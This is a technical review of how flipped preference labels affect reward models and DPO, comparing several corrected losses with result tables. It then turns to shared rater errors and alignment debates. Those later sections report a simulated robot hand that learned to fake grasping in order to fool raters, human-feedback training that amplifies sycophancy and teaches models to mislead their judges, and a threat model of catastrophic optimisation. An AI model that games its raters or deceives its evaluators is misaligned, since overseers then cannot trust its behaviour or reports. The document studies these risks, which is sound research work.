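In tests with soft labels from a language model, the new loss did best relative to the alternatives when most labels were only moderately confident. Like filtering, it can't identify random flips. If every pair is equally likely to be flipped, 2p − 1 is the same for all pairs, and using the loss is equivalent to lowering β.

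### Why steady accuracy and sensitive win rates are compatible

Gao and colleagues call the results of training "highly sensitive" to noise, whereas Shen and colleagues describe reward models as extremely invariant to it. The two descriptions mostly refer to different flip rates. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures are for training with 30% of preference labels flipped. Win rates also fell only gradually up to that rate, but they fell steeply above 40%.

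Reward models also lose accuracy faster at high flip rates, in the studies that have tested them. Wu's smaller model lost 4.5 points of accuracy as the flip rate rose from 0 to 30%, and another 13 points between 30% and 50%.

The squared rule predicts such a bend. With 10% of clean labels flipped, a set of pairs is as informative as a clean set 64% of its size, a loss that a developer with plenty of data may not notice. Raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% removes three quarters of the remaining information. At 50% none is left, and collecting more data cannot make up for the loss.

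The measures also have different ranges. Accuracy on HH-RLHF can fall only from about 67% to 50%, while the win rate in Gao and colleagues' experiments could fall further. It lost 20 to 30 points as noise rose beyond 40% and ended just below 50%, so it was probably still around 70% at 40% noise. The same proportional loss of benefit therefore lowers the win rate by more points than it lowers accuracy.

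Errors in the existing labels further complicate the comparison. Gao and colleagues started from labels that matched their judge exactly. Shen and Wu added flips to human datasets that already contained errors, so flipping 30% of the labels may have left about 40% wrong. Their reward models may therefore have tolerated more noise than the flip rate indicates. They also measured accuracy on test labels that contained errors, which hid part of the damage.

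Developers most need to know how close a dataset's flip rate is to 50%. Underestimating the rate by five points makes little difference if it is 20%, but could lower the win rate by 10 to 15 points if it is 40%.

### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

If flips act like a loss of data, the harm they do depends on how much a language model benefits from more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures this benefit for best-of-N. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each Qwen3 model, the paper reports the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192, so it does not count losses from over-optimisation.

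The peak gain closely follows a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The gain therefore grows very slowly with M, since a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The theory behind this form treats the problem as choosing from a list. Suppose that the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A language model can depart from its original behaviour only by a limited amount D, measured by KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between two language models. The average gain in reward is then at most

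s √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M follows in three steps. First, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Second, about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Third, the best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most about s√(2 log n). The part with D arises because choosing the best of N responses requires a divergence of about log N. Once D exceeds log(pM), the data can't support further optimisation, and continuing risks over-optimisation.

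Noise leaves this upper limit unchanged, because the proof holds even if the language model knows the exact reward of every compared response. Noise could change how close one can get to the limit. The paper addresses this with a construction that takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and ranks the responses by their share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 responses with 773 comparisons each. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, some of a response's wins and losses are wrong, but over enough comparisons the errors average out and the ranking comes close to the true one.

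With or without noise, the construction therefore approaches a gain of

s √(2 min{D, log(p√(2M))})

as D and M grow. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit. Noise lowers the guaranteed gain for a finite M and increases the number of comparisons needed to approach the formula.

The proof gives little indication of how many comparisons that takes in practice. If the temperature of the noise equals s, which makes roughly a quarter of the labels wrong, the proof's bound on the loss from noise stays above one standard deviation of reward until M is around 10⁷⁰. The true loss is surely much smaller, but the evidence for realistic datasets has to come from the experiments.

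A third of the labels were wrong in the noisy runs. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the square-root curve explained 99% of the variation in peak gain with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, a curve in log M fitted equally well, so the noisy results don't favour either form. A good fit also doesn't show that the gains were as large with noise, because they could be lower at every value of M and still follow a curve of the same shape.

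The experiments also differ from the construction in the proof. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so a reward model couldn't average several labels for the same response and had to combine evidence from similar responses. The paper used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, rather than training any language models on the rewards.

The wrong labels in these runs fell mostly on close pairs. The effect of uniform flips can be calculated by combining the fitted curve with the squared rule. The table gives the resulting estimates of how much of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each flip rate would undo.

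| Flip rate | Equivalent number of clean comparisons | Share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,000 | 6% |
| 20% | 108,000 | 14% |
| 30% | 48,000 | 26% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 48% |
| 45% | 3,000 | 71% |

The losses grow faster at higher flip rates, much as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also depend on the size of the dataset. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons with 40% flipped is equivalent to 400 unflipped comparisons, which is below the range the paper tested.

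### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning is slow when rewards have low variance. At each step, training raises the probability of responses that score above the language model's current average and lowers the probability of those below it, in proportion to the difference, so if all the likely responses score about the same, the model hardly changes. They also proved that the gradient can't grow rapidly during training when the reward variance is low, so the model can't recover quickly.

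The main experiment used seven rewards to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The rewards were first put on a common scale. One was the gold reward, and another was a compressed version of it with the same ranking but a variance of only 0.11. The other five were ordinary reward models, which ranked 59 to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The compressed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one ordinary reward model did better than the gold reward.

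After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are imprecise because they cover only six reward models, the five ordinary ones and the compressed one, and the negative correlation depends on including the compressed one. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because with an imperfect reward model the gold score levelled off sooner and could then decline.

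Flipped labels also compress rewards, but Razin and colleagues didn't test label noise. The comparison is also limited because rescaling the rewards undoes all of the compression except the extra shrinkage of large margins. Small differences between responses then count for more than before, which may even help when a language model's own responses are all fairly similar.

Estimation error is likely to be a bigger problem, because rescaling the shrunken margins magnifies it too. The variance can then look adequate even though much of it is error. High variance without accuracy is risky. One of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested had the highest variance for every language model they tried and produced the largest increase in its own score, but the gold score did not rise accordingly.

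## Loss functions that correct for flips, 2013 to 2026

Randomly flipping labels with probability ε destroys information, so training needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many preference pairs. It also shrinks the learned reward margins. A different loss function can undo the shrinkage and may reduce memorisation of flipped pairs, but it can't recover the lost information. Researchers have adapted several such losses from classification with noisy labels. Most outperform plain DPO in tests with random flips, but researchers proposing their own methods ran nearly all of these tests.

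### A loss that is right on average

Natarajan and colleagues proposed an unbiased loss for noisy two-class labels in 2013. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied the same construction to preferences to get robust DPO (rDPO).

Suppose "blue" really is the better response, and the model gives it a margin of m over "green". Let L₊ = log(1 + exp(−m)) be the ordinary loss for the correct label and L₋ = log(1 + exp(m)) the ordinary loss for the flipped one. The aim is to replace them with losses A and B whose average over random flips equals the clean loss. If "blue" is better, this requires (1 − ε)A + εB = L₊. If "green" were better, it would require εA + (1 − ε)B = L₋. Solving the two equations gives

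A = ((1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋) / (1 − 2ε)

B = ((1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊) / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 1.5, the ordinary losses L₊ and L₋ are 0.20 and 1.70. With 30% flips, the corrected losses A and B are −0.92 and 2.83. The corrected losses average 0.7 × (−0.92) + 0.3 × 2.83, or 0.20, which is the clean loss. The ordinary losses would average 0.65.

The correction increases the random error. A and B differ by m/(1 − 2ε), so the standard deviation for one pair is m√(ε(1−ε))/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the values at a margin of 1.5.

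| Flip rate | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 30% | −0.92 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| 40% | −2.80 | 4.70 | 0.20 | 3.67 |
| 45% | −6.55 | 8.45 | 0.20 | 7.46 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change which model is best. But it also shrinks the average loss by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to error stays the same. In their guarantee for a simplified language model, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels.

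Another drawback is that the loss for a single recorded label has no lower limit. With 30% flips, the loss on each pair always pushes its recorded margin up with a strength of at least 0.75, however large the margin already is. Flipped labels on similar pairs normally keep the margin from growing indefinitely, but a network that can fit every pair separately can keep lowering its loss by memorising all the pairs, including the flipped ones. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the weights.

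In the main rDPO experiment, a GPT-2 model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model, and the training set contained 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. PPO reached 0.94 with a reward model trained on the unbiased loss and 0.78 with one trained on the ordinary loss. These are large gains, but the task is easy and the flips have exactly the form that the method assumes.

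They also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without adding flips. Of the assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%, 10% gave the best accuracy, although about a quarter of these labels are probably wrong. One likely reason the best rate was lower is that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for disagreement on close pairs, so a correction is needed only for errors beyond that.

### Label smoothing and its finite target

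Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, adds the loss for the opposite label where rDPO subtracts it. If s is the recorded margin, meaning the score of the response marked preferred minus that of the response marked rejected, the loss is

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−s)) + ε log(1 + exp(s))

This loss is label smoothing with two classes. For a single label, it is lowest when the margin s equals log((1−ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 10% and 0.85 for ε = 30%. If the margin grows beyond that point, training reduces it. Ordinary DPO has no such minimum, because its loss for a recorded label keeps falling as the margin grows.

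Label smoothing gives each pair a finite target margin, which limits how confidently a network can memorise a flipped pair. On average, though, smoothing has the same effect as flipping more labels. If 30% of the labels are flipped and the developer also smooths by 30%, the average loss is the same as for a dataset with 42% flips. A pair on which all careful raters agree then has a target margin of 0.32, compared with 0.85 from the flips alone. Smoothing therefore adds to the shrinkage of the margin that rDPO removes.

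This is probably why conservative DPO does so poorly against random flips. In the film-review experiment it scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO.

### Including flips in the preference formula

A third option keeps the same loss but changes the predicted probability. If the model's margin s gives the recorded label a probability of σ(s) before flips, and labels flip with probability ε, then the recorded label's probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(s). The loss is the negative logarithm of that. Christiano and colleagues used this formula in 2017, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

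Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived an equivalent loss from the relation between clean and noisy reward models. They call it URM when it trains a reward model and UDPO when it trains a language model directly. In their notation it is

−log((exp(s) + a) / (exp(s) + 1)), with a = ε/(1 − ε)

which differs from the 2017 formula only by a constant.

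Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected this loss as biased because its average over flips isn't the clean loss. This bias matters less than it seems to, because with unlimited data and the right flip rate, the loss is lowest when the model's preference probabilities match the true ones, so it recovers the full margins. The loss also has a lower limit, and a pair's influence on training fades as the model assigns its label a lower probability.

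Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, but Wang and colleagues prove that developers can assume a high one if raters would always agree without flips. When raters would disagree even without flips, assuming too high a rate can distort the margin the model learns. Suppose 82% of raters prefer "blue", no labels are flipped, and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. The formula can't produce a probability above 80%, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past its true value of 1.5. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it no longer learns how strong the preference is.

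### Why DPO gives flipped pairs so much weight

DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−s), so flipped pairs get the highest weights once the model has learned the right order. On clean data, this weighting is sensible because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped and the model already puts every pair in the right order with a margin of 3. Each flipped pair then has a weight of 0.95 and each correctly labeled pair a weight of 0.05, so the flipped pairs make up 69% of the total weight.

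*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration of the gradient in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO for three passes through its data. A small share of the pairs in each batch came to supply a large part of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving or fell. These pairs were not necessarily mislabelled, because a difficult pair with a correct label also produces a large gradient.

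Liang, Chen and colleagues give more direct evidence of harm in *ROPO* (2024). They flipped 20% of the labels, then used DPO to train Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts. The model's win rate against the summaries that human raters had preferred fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. This decline is consistent with memorisation, since later passes repeat the same flipped labels.

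### Symmetric losses

Some losses tolerate random flips without any estimate of the flip rate. Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2017 that this holds in classification if the losses for all possible labels add up to a constant. For a preference pair, the condition is

ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) = C

where ℓ(s) is the loss at recorded margin s. Let m again be the margin in favour of the truly better response. The average loss over random flips is then

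(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εC

For any flip rate below 50%, flipping labels multiplies the clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same model has the lowest loss with or without the flips.

The logistic loss in DPO fails the condition that the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant. Their sum is 1.39 at a margin of zero, 1.90 at 1.5 and 5.01 at 5. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(s) = σ(−s), satisfies the condition because σ(−s) + σ(s) is always 1. Its gradient weight, σ(s)σ(−s), is largest at a margin of zero and approaches zero when the model is confident, whether or not its prediction matches the label.

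The sigmoid loss discards information about how strongly raters prefer a response. Liang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best model gives the preferred response in every pair an unlimited margin, whether 55% or 99% of raters prefer it. Training with this loss can also fail to fix large errors on correctly labelled pairs, because their gradient is as small as that of a flipped pair.

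Liang and colleagues therefore keep some of the DPO loss in theirs:

ℓ_ROPO = (4α/(1+α)²) ℓ_DPO + (4α²/(1+α)²) σ(−s)

In this formula, α controls how much the sigmoid part outweighs the DPO part and is unrelated to the dilution ratio. The experiments mostly used α = 14, which gives the sigmoid part a coefficient of 3.48 and the DPO part 0.25.

The next table compares gradient weights at three recorded margins, calculated from the formulas with ε = 30% where a loss requires a flip rate. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the learning rate can offset differences in overall size.

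| Loss | Recorded margin −3 | Recorded margin 0 | Recorded margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| rDPO | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| UDPO | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| ROPO (α = 14) | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

rDPO still pushes hardest on pairs that contradict the model. It relies on a strong push from the correctly labelled pairs to outweigh them. UDPO and ROPO give most weight to pairs about which the model is undecided.

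The full ROPO method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and generates new responses for their prompts. High loss is a better sign of a flip under ROPO's loss than under DPO's. In one test with Llama-2-7B, flipped pairs made up 60% of the discarded pairs with ROPO's loss and about 34% with DPO's.

In Liang and colleagues' comparison, changing the loss helped more with flipped labels than this filtering, which they call the most effective part of the method. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, changing the loss raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering added 1.7 points, and the new responses took away 0.4. With the original labels, changing the loss lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, and the new responses produced most of the final gain.

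### Reweighting pairs

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, changes how DPO combines the pairs in a batch. Ordinary DPO takes the average of log σ(s). Dr. DPO uses

L = −β′ log( average of exp(log σ(s)/β′) )

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. The effect is to multiply each pair's gradient by σ(s)^(1/β′), divided by the batch average of that quantity. Take two pairs whose values of log σ(s) are −0.1 and −1.0, the second of them flipped. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0. With β′ = 1, the recommended default, they are 1.42 and 0.58.

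Wu and colleagues derive Dr. DPO from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a model for the worst plausible change in its data. But Dr. DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the model already fits, which is closer to assuming the best. Its robustness has a simpler explanation at the default setting, β′ = 1, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the average σ(s). Minimising that over a whole dataset is the same as minimising the average of σ(−s), which is the sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO is therefore essentially a symmetric loss too, though small batches make it differ slightly from the sigmoid loss.

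On the helpfulness and harmlessness data with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Dr. DPO's implicit reward ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly with the original labels and 58.8% with 40% added flips. DPO's figures were 63.6% and 55.2%. When GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those marked preferred in the dataset, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0% with 40% of the labels flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Flipping labels at random shouldn't improve a model, so differences of about five points in these win rates could come from chance or the choice of settings.

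### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

All of these losses treat flips as equally likely on every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces FA-DPO, which keeps the 2017 formula but estimates ε separately for each pair. A small logistic model makes this estimate from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the logistic model and the language model. If a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, its gradient reverses, which amounts to relabelling the pair.

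In their tests, Xu and colleagues used another logistic model, based on the same kinds of features, to choose which pairs to flip. They gave FA-DPO's flip model only the lengths, so that it couldn't match the rule exactly. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO ranked 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, barely above chance. With FA-DPO it ranked 70.8% correctly, close to the 73.1% it reached with the original labels. No method could get that close with 40% random flips and the same number of pairs. The flips in these tests followed a rule, so a model that learned an approximation of the rule could undo most of them.

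Despite the missing features, the test still favours FA-DPO, much as random flips favour rDPO. The model used to select the flips and the one fitted by FA-DPO were both logistic and had length among their inputs. Real errors may depend on qualities that no simple feature captures.

Labels alone also can't separate a high flip rate from a close comparison, because both produce disagreement. The proof that FA-DPO finds the right flip rates assumes that the model's preference probabilities are already correct. In practice, the method depends on training the flip model before starting to alternate. On a second dataset with 20% flips, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy between 97% and 99% with this step, but between 77% and 85% without it.

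### Results with 20% and 40% added flips

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data (HH) and on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). GPT-5 compared each model's responses with those of the same model before preference tuning. The table gives win rates, with the share of added flips at the top. IPO is the variant of DPO with a squared loss.

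| Method | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
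| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

With 40% added flips, rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO all beat DPO by more than ten points. The differences among these three are much smaller and vary by dataset. Conservative DPO did no better than DPO overall, as its effect on margins would suggest. Liu and colleagues found the same order on safety data without added flips. With Llama-3.2-3B, the win rates were 72.9% for conservative DPO, 73.7% for DPO, 81.3% for rDPO and 83.8% for Dr. DPO.

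Both datasets contain errors before any flips are added, so the columns headed 0% don't describe clean data. If a random quarter of the HH labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all the labels at random would leave 45% wrong. A developer who set ε to 40% would then correct for too few errors.

The gains at 0% also don't all come from correcting errors. IPO was not designed to correct flips, yet it beat DPO by 14 points on the original TL;DR labels, the same margin as UDPO. Some of the advantage may come from how far each loss moves the model from its starting point. Lowering β in DPO also moves the model further, but it isn't a full substitute. When Wu and colleagues tried this on film reviews with 40% flips, the model still did worse than one trained on clean labels.

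Results for the same method vary widely between papers. At 40% added flips, rDPO beat DPO by 10 to 21 points in Wang and colleagues' tests on two models and two datasets. In Liang and colleagues' tests, which used different models and mostly different datasets, the advantage ranged from half a point to 11 points. Authors have an incentive to tune their own method carefully, and a poor choice of β or ε can lower a baseline's score by several points.

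Corrected losses help less with best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the reward scores. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models and used each to choose the best of 20 responses. At 40% added flips, URM raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-3B by 3 points on HH and 8 on TL;DR. UDPO improved on DPO by 16 and 21 points.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Two Minds Better Than One*, which presents a competing method. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on three datasets. The table gives average pairwise accuracy on test pairs from the same datasets and from RewardBench.

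| Reward model | 0% added flips | 20% added flips | 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Unbiased loss (rDPO) | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO's loss | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| Collaborative training | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

The corrected losses gained about two points at 20% flips and nothing at 40%. Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the ordinary loss and trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. The idea came from image classification with noisy labels. A model that selects its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its current mistakes. At 40% flips, a single model that selected its own pairs reached 67.6% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 74.4% for the two models trained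 together.

### Checking labels or collecting more

Relabelling adds information, which no loss function can do. At a flip rate of 30%, one carefully checked label carries as much information as about six unchecked ones, and at 40% as much as about 25. A dataset of 10,000 pairs with 40% flips therefore carries roughly as much information as 400 clean pairs. Checking 1,000 of the pairs at random raises that to about 1,360.

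The developer gets the full benefit of the checked labels only by giving them more weight. If all 10,000 pairs go into ordinary training together, the overall flip rate falls from 40% to 36%, and the set is equivalent to only about 780 clean pairs. A simple way to add the weight is to set ε in FA-DPO's formula to zero for the checked pairs and leave it at 40% for the rest.

Checking the most suspicious labels first should find more errors per hour of work. RLTHF (2025) has a language model label the data, then uses a reward model's scores to choose which labels people check. But a reward model trained on noisy labels will miss the errors it has learned to repeat.

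Checking a small random sample of labels is useful even for a developer who prefers a corrected loss, because most of these losses need a flip rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the dataset. For 10,000 pairs, that means 500 new labels, which is enough to estimate a flip rate of 30% to within about four percentage points. The new labels have to be reliable, and some of their disagreement with the old ones will come from close pairs on which neither rater is wrong.

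For many reward models, ordinary training on more pairs is enough. If the flips are random and affect 20% of labels, 2.8 times as many pairs make up for the lost information, and rescaling the rewards removes most of the shrinkage. A corrected loss is more useful when a developer trains with DPO for several passes over a fixed dataset, because the margins then determine how much the language model changes, and it trains on the same flipped pairs repeatedly. When the flip rate is near 50%, checking labels is a better use of effort.

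## Errors that raters share, and what the image results imply for alignment, 2022 to 2026

Extra data and corrected losses can compensate for randomly flipped labels because raters still prefer the better response in most comparisons. They don't help when most raters prefer the worse response, because collecting more of the same labels only reinforces the mistake. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about how dangerous such shared errors are, and the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues have become part of that debate.

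### Yudkowsky's argument about predictable errors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Item 20, the subject of the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, concerns training on human feedback. Yudkowsky writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts ratings accurately must therefore predict the errors too. If a system then maximises the predicted rating, it will favour the cases that people overrate. In a chatbot the result might be flattery, but Yudkowsky expects it to be fatal in a system powerful enough to find and exploit the worst errors.

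OpenAI saw a harmless case of shared rater error in 2017, when researchers used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping the ball. Even a careful rater could have made this mistake from that camera angle, so hiring more raters to watch the same video would not have helped much.

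Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* is a conditional claim about what happens if a system learns the ratings perfectly and maximises them perfectly. Yudkowsky also allows that people might solve alignment with a century of work and unlimited retries, but argues that they are not on course to solve it on the first critical try.

### Davis's question about label noise

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Doomimir is sure that systems built with anything like current methods won't want what people want, while Simplicia is more hopeful. Doomimir argues that raters' mistakes will reward a model for working out what gets a high rating instead of adopting the goals the raters had in mind. The dialogue counters this argument with the image results.

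Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with the evidence on label noise. A network can learn MNIST digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should then cause "death" and not a small loss of performance. The conversation is interrupted before Doomimir can present any evidence in reply.

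Some noisy labels are correct by chance, so the ratio is less extreme than it sounds. With those included among the correct labels, there are six wrong labels for every correct one.

Besides MNIST, Simplicia cites modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Networks trained on some of the addition problems learn a method that also solves the rest, although one could argue in the abstract that a network should always overfit, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. When experiments and thought experiments disagree, Simplicia isn't sure which to trust, since either may rest on assumptions that don't apply to the systems in question.

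### Minority errors and majority errors

Defenders of item 20 can reply that Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct label at least as common as every wrong one, even in their structured-noise experiment, and that accuracy fell sharply once a wrong label became as common as the correct one. The network was learning whichever label was most common. If most raters give the wrong answer to some kind of question, the same result predicts that a network will learn that wrong answer.

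The optimists can fairly reply that the structured noise was also predictable. A network that saw many 4s labelled "9" could have learned to call them 9s, but it didn't until "4" and "9" were about equally common as labels for those images. A predictable error therefore harms accuracy only if most raters make it, at least on some recognisable kind of case.

A narrower version of item 20 survives this objection. With preference pairs, it applies when more than half of the labels are wrong on some recognisable kind of comparison, which can happen even if the overall error rate is low. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about how common such comparisons are, which experiments on MNIST can't settle.

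Having several people label each pair doesn't remove errors that most raters make. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) notes that majority voting fails to recover the true label once incorrect annotations dominate. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the worse response on some kind of question. A majority vote is then wrong 65% of the time with three raters, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. The agreement also becomes clearer as raters are added, so a developer who uses agreement as a sign of quality would keep these labels and discard better ones.

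### What top-1 accuracy conceals

A network can also learn an error without losing accuracy, because top-1 accuracy depends only on the label the network rates most probable. If 20% of the 1s in a training set are labeled "7", the network can learn to give "7" a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, but its top answer will still be "1". If it sampled its answers from these probabilities, as language models often do, it would answer "7" for about 20% of the 1s.

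Whether this matters for preference training depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give a right and a wrong answer, and a share q of raters prefers the wrong one. A reward model that matches these ratings gives the right answer a margin of log((1 − q)/q). By the formula for the best solution in reinforcement learning, the trained model's odds of giving the right answer are then

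((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The table gives the resulting share of wrong answers.

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Wrong answers, β = 1 | Wrong answers, β = 0.5 | Wrong answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' error rate. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation, which nearly eliminates an error made by 20% of raters but leads the model to make an error shared by 60% almost every time. This supports the optimists' claim that training can produce a model that errs less often than its raters, as well as Yudkowsky's claim that optimising harder makes shared errors worse.

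The calculation assumes that the wrong answer is already as likely as the right one. In practice, a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point makes it unlikely to find strange responses that raters would overrate. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary preference training resembles the perfect maximisation in item 20. The reason is weaker for developers who optimise much harder, and for errors such as flattery, which language models can easily produce from the start.

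Two papers that Wu cites suggest that such amplification can occur in practice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue that training on human feedback can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when the raters' labels are biased. Wen and colleagues (2025) report that this kind of training can teach language models to mislead the people who judge them.

However, label errors can reduce accuracy even when the correct label remains the most common, so top-1 scoring doesn't fully explain the image results. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy declined as Rolnick and colleagues added noise, even though the correct label was still about 200 times as common as any wrong one at the highest dilution ratio. The likely reason is that the network had limited data and training time. The decline is another reason not to assume that the loss from biased ratings will be small.

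### How accurate a powerful system would have to be

Even Simplicia's "small performance reduction" could be too large. The best-known MNIST result is about 90% accuracy, which is impressive for a network trained mostly on wrong labels but poor for a system that makes many important decisions. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in 44 decisions would be about 1%. With a risk of one in 10,000 per decision, the chance of avoiding disaster in 10,000 decisions would still be only 37%.

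This arithmetic isn't a forecast, because most errors aren't disasters and a system's errors are unlikely to be independent. A system that can reflect on its own goals might notice that one decision is inconsistent with the rest and look for the mistake. But dependence can also make things worse, because a system that has learned an error that its raters share may repeat it in every situation of the same kind. Reflection won't help if the error is part of the standard the system uses to check itself.

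Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for this part of the dispute. A model that gets 10% of harmless questions wrong may be safer than one that gets 0.1% of questions wrong, if those are all about whether to deceive its developers. The image experiments weighted every mistake equally and involved no search for inputs on which the network would fail.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

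Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI responses. Each participant judged 20 pairs. After four of these judgments, Wu secretly showed participants the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One pair of responses answered a question about why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

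Psychologists call this choice blindness, though it is less complete than the headline figure suggests. About a third of the explanations matched the response the participant had actually chosen, so some memory of the choice remained. Another third or so were too vague to match either response, and only 21% clearly drew on the swapped text. The page also showed only one response, whereas many professional labelling tools keep both visible.

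Wu swapped the responses after each participant had chosen, when an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded the real choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. The experiment shows that asking raters to confirm or explain their labels is a poor way to catch mistakes. It also suggests that raters often have only weak preferences between two unfamiliar texts.

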